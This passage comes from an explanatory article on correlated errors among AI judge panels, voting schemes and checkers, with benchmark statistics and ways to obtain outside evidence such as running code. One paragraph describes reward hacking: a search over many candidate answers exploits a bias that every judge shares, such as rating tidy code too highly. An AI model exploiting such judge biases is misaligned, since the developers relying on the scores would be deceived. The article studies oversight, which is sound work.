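| MNLI (main task) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member. But identifying that member requires correct labels, so a developer without them might still prefer the panel to a judge chosen at random.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 main questions, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. Agreement was still some evidence that an answer was correct, since accuracy was only 63.1% on questions where the judges disagreed.

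Repeated answers from a single model can be even less reliable. Ding asked GPT-4.1 many graduate-level science questions, 50 times each. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Seven judges with the original average correlation would have given 2.1 effective votes, so the chosen judges were somewhat more correlated than the full panel. The three most correlated pairs each joined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation slightly, from 0.39 to 0.46.

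Better ways of combining votes made little difference. One method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement among judges, and another weights judges by their accuracy on labeled questions. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and its independent counterpart on any of the four datasets. As with mixtures of supervisors, no weighting removes a mistake that all the judges make.

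Ambiguous questions probably explain some of the correlation. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth only 4 to 6 independent votes on these tasks. Grouping questions by how much people disagreed explained 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, or 14% with finer groups, but the questions that confuse models aren't necessarily the ones people disagree on.

The judges may also share a more specific error. On the 51 main questions that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the mistakes were answers of "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all the questions. One possible cause is words like "never" and "nobody", which were the spurious cue in an earlier dataset of this kind. Rewriting the sentences without those words could test this.

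Shared errors become more harmful when developers use a panel's score to choose among many answers, because the highest-scoring answer tends to be one that the panel has overrated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of judges and candidate answers, the part of this overrating that comes from varying errors shrinks as the judges become less correlated. But independence doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. If every judge slightly overrates tidy code, a search over thousands of programs will tend to find very tidy ones, even if the judges' other errors average out completely.

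### When every model is wrong

Chen points out an exact limit on any system that chooses one answer from a group of models. No voting scheme or selection method can choose a correct answer when every model is wrong, so if that happens on a share β of the questions, the system can be right on at most 1 − β of them. As the earlier example of three models showed, correlations between pairs of models don't determine β.

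The limit is simple mathematics, but the evidence on how often it matters has changed. Chen originally reported that all 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems. In September 2026 the project's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), published a correction after an audit traced all 17 cases to evaluation errors. Sixteen were grading errors; for instance, the answer key contained "x=5" or "864 inches²" in a form that no response could match. In the other case, an answer had been cut off.

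The corrected count is zero out of 330. The original study had also found 10 of 79 science questions that every model got wrong when the answer options were removed, but most of those 10 made no sense without the options. For each of 54 questions that did make sense without them, at least one model answered correctly. The only remaining case was one of 124 questions on MMLU-Pro, and reviewers considered it ambiguous.

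It seems rare for all of today's models to share a blind spot on these benchmarks, although zero failures in 330 questions is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. This is good news about the models' combined knowledge, but much weaker evidence about oversight. One correct answer among the 67 models keeps a question from counting toward β, even if the other 66 make the same mistake, whereas a supervisor and a student are only two models. When one model disagrees with 66 others, a system without the answer key also has little reason to trust that model.

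On the mathematics problems, the best single model scored 98.8%, so choosing perfectly among all 67 models on each question could have added at most 1.2 points. Where the best model leaves more room for improvement, *CO · FAILURE* concludes that the difficulty is knowing which model to trust on each question.

### A stronger checker or a different one

False agreement depends on accuracy as well as correlation, so a more accurate checker can reduce it more than a less correlated one. The reviewed model in the earlier example wrongly accepts 5% of false claims. With a checker from the same family that accepts 10%, false agreement is 2.9%. A checker from another family that also accepts 10% lowers it to 2.2%. A checker from the same family that accepts only 5% lowers it to 2.0%, with the correlation still at 0.36.

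That advantage disappears if the stronger checker's correlation with the reviewed model exceeds about 0.41. This could well happen, because models' errors tend to overlap more as the models become more capable.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests both options. It compares two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments about essays, chatbot answers and other texts. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Since they work so differently from language models, one might expect the two kinds of judge to make different mistakes.

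On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50% expected if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three developers also repeated these errors.

The researchers also simulated a system that accepts a decision model's confident verdicts and sends uncertain cases to a language model. The system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when they used the right answers to set the confidence threshold. When they replaced the inexpensive language models with stronger ones, it was at most 1.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, inexpensive or not.

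The human ratings might explain some of this overlap. Many of the tasks used graded scales, and on most of these the language models and Jev gave lower ratings than people did, perhaps because the people followed conventions that weren't in the instructions. A judge's most confident errors may also include cases where the human rating is wrong. Still, a different output format doesn't guarantee different mistakes. The Decider is a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen3.8-27B, so it didn't start from fundamentally different training.

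### Evidence from outside the models

A checker that shares the first model's training can still be useful if it obtains information that neither model had. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains why a model can improve on its own work when it acts as a checker. The model can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ, concentrate on one claim at a time, look up a source or repeat a calculation, and follow checks that people have written.

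Only some of these methods help against a shared spurious feature. Comparing attempts reveals only errors that vary from one attempt to the next, and a model that relies on grass may call the camel a cow every time. Looking up where and when the photograph was taken could reveal the error, because the answer wouldn't depend on how either model reads the picture. A written checklist could also help if it included checking for a hump.

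Running a program gives especially direct outside evidence. Suppose two models tend to treat tidy, well-commented code as safe. An engineer can run such code on an input designed to exploit a suspected flaw. If the attack succeeds, the code is unsafe, however tidy and well commented it is.

Models can imitate some of this without running any code. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a model trained to predict programs' outputs helped choose among candidate solutions to programming problems. Its predictions were only slightly less useful than running the tests. The checker could start from the same base model as the solver. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training one copy to solve problems and another to predict outputs worked better than training a single copy to do both.

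Checking can still be useful when both models share pretraining. Predicting a program's output step by step is a narrower task than judging whether the program looks right, and it probably leaves less room for a misleading impression. But if both models misunderstand the same programming command, only running the code will reveal the mistake.

Tests can also be wrong. Some programming problems in Chen's study had more than one correct output, and it wasn't clear that each problem had been solved by at least one model until special graders accepted all the correct outputs. OpenAI audited the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that uses tests to grade changes to software, for flaws. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

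Whether a test is independent also depends on who writes it. Suppose a task asks for a program that deletes accounts after 30 days without a login, and a model reads this as 30 days after the account was created. If the same model writes the tests, they will probably contain the same misreading, and the program will pass. The program would fail a test that a person wrote from the original request, if the test included an old account whose owner logged in yesterday.
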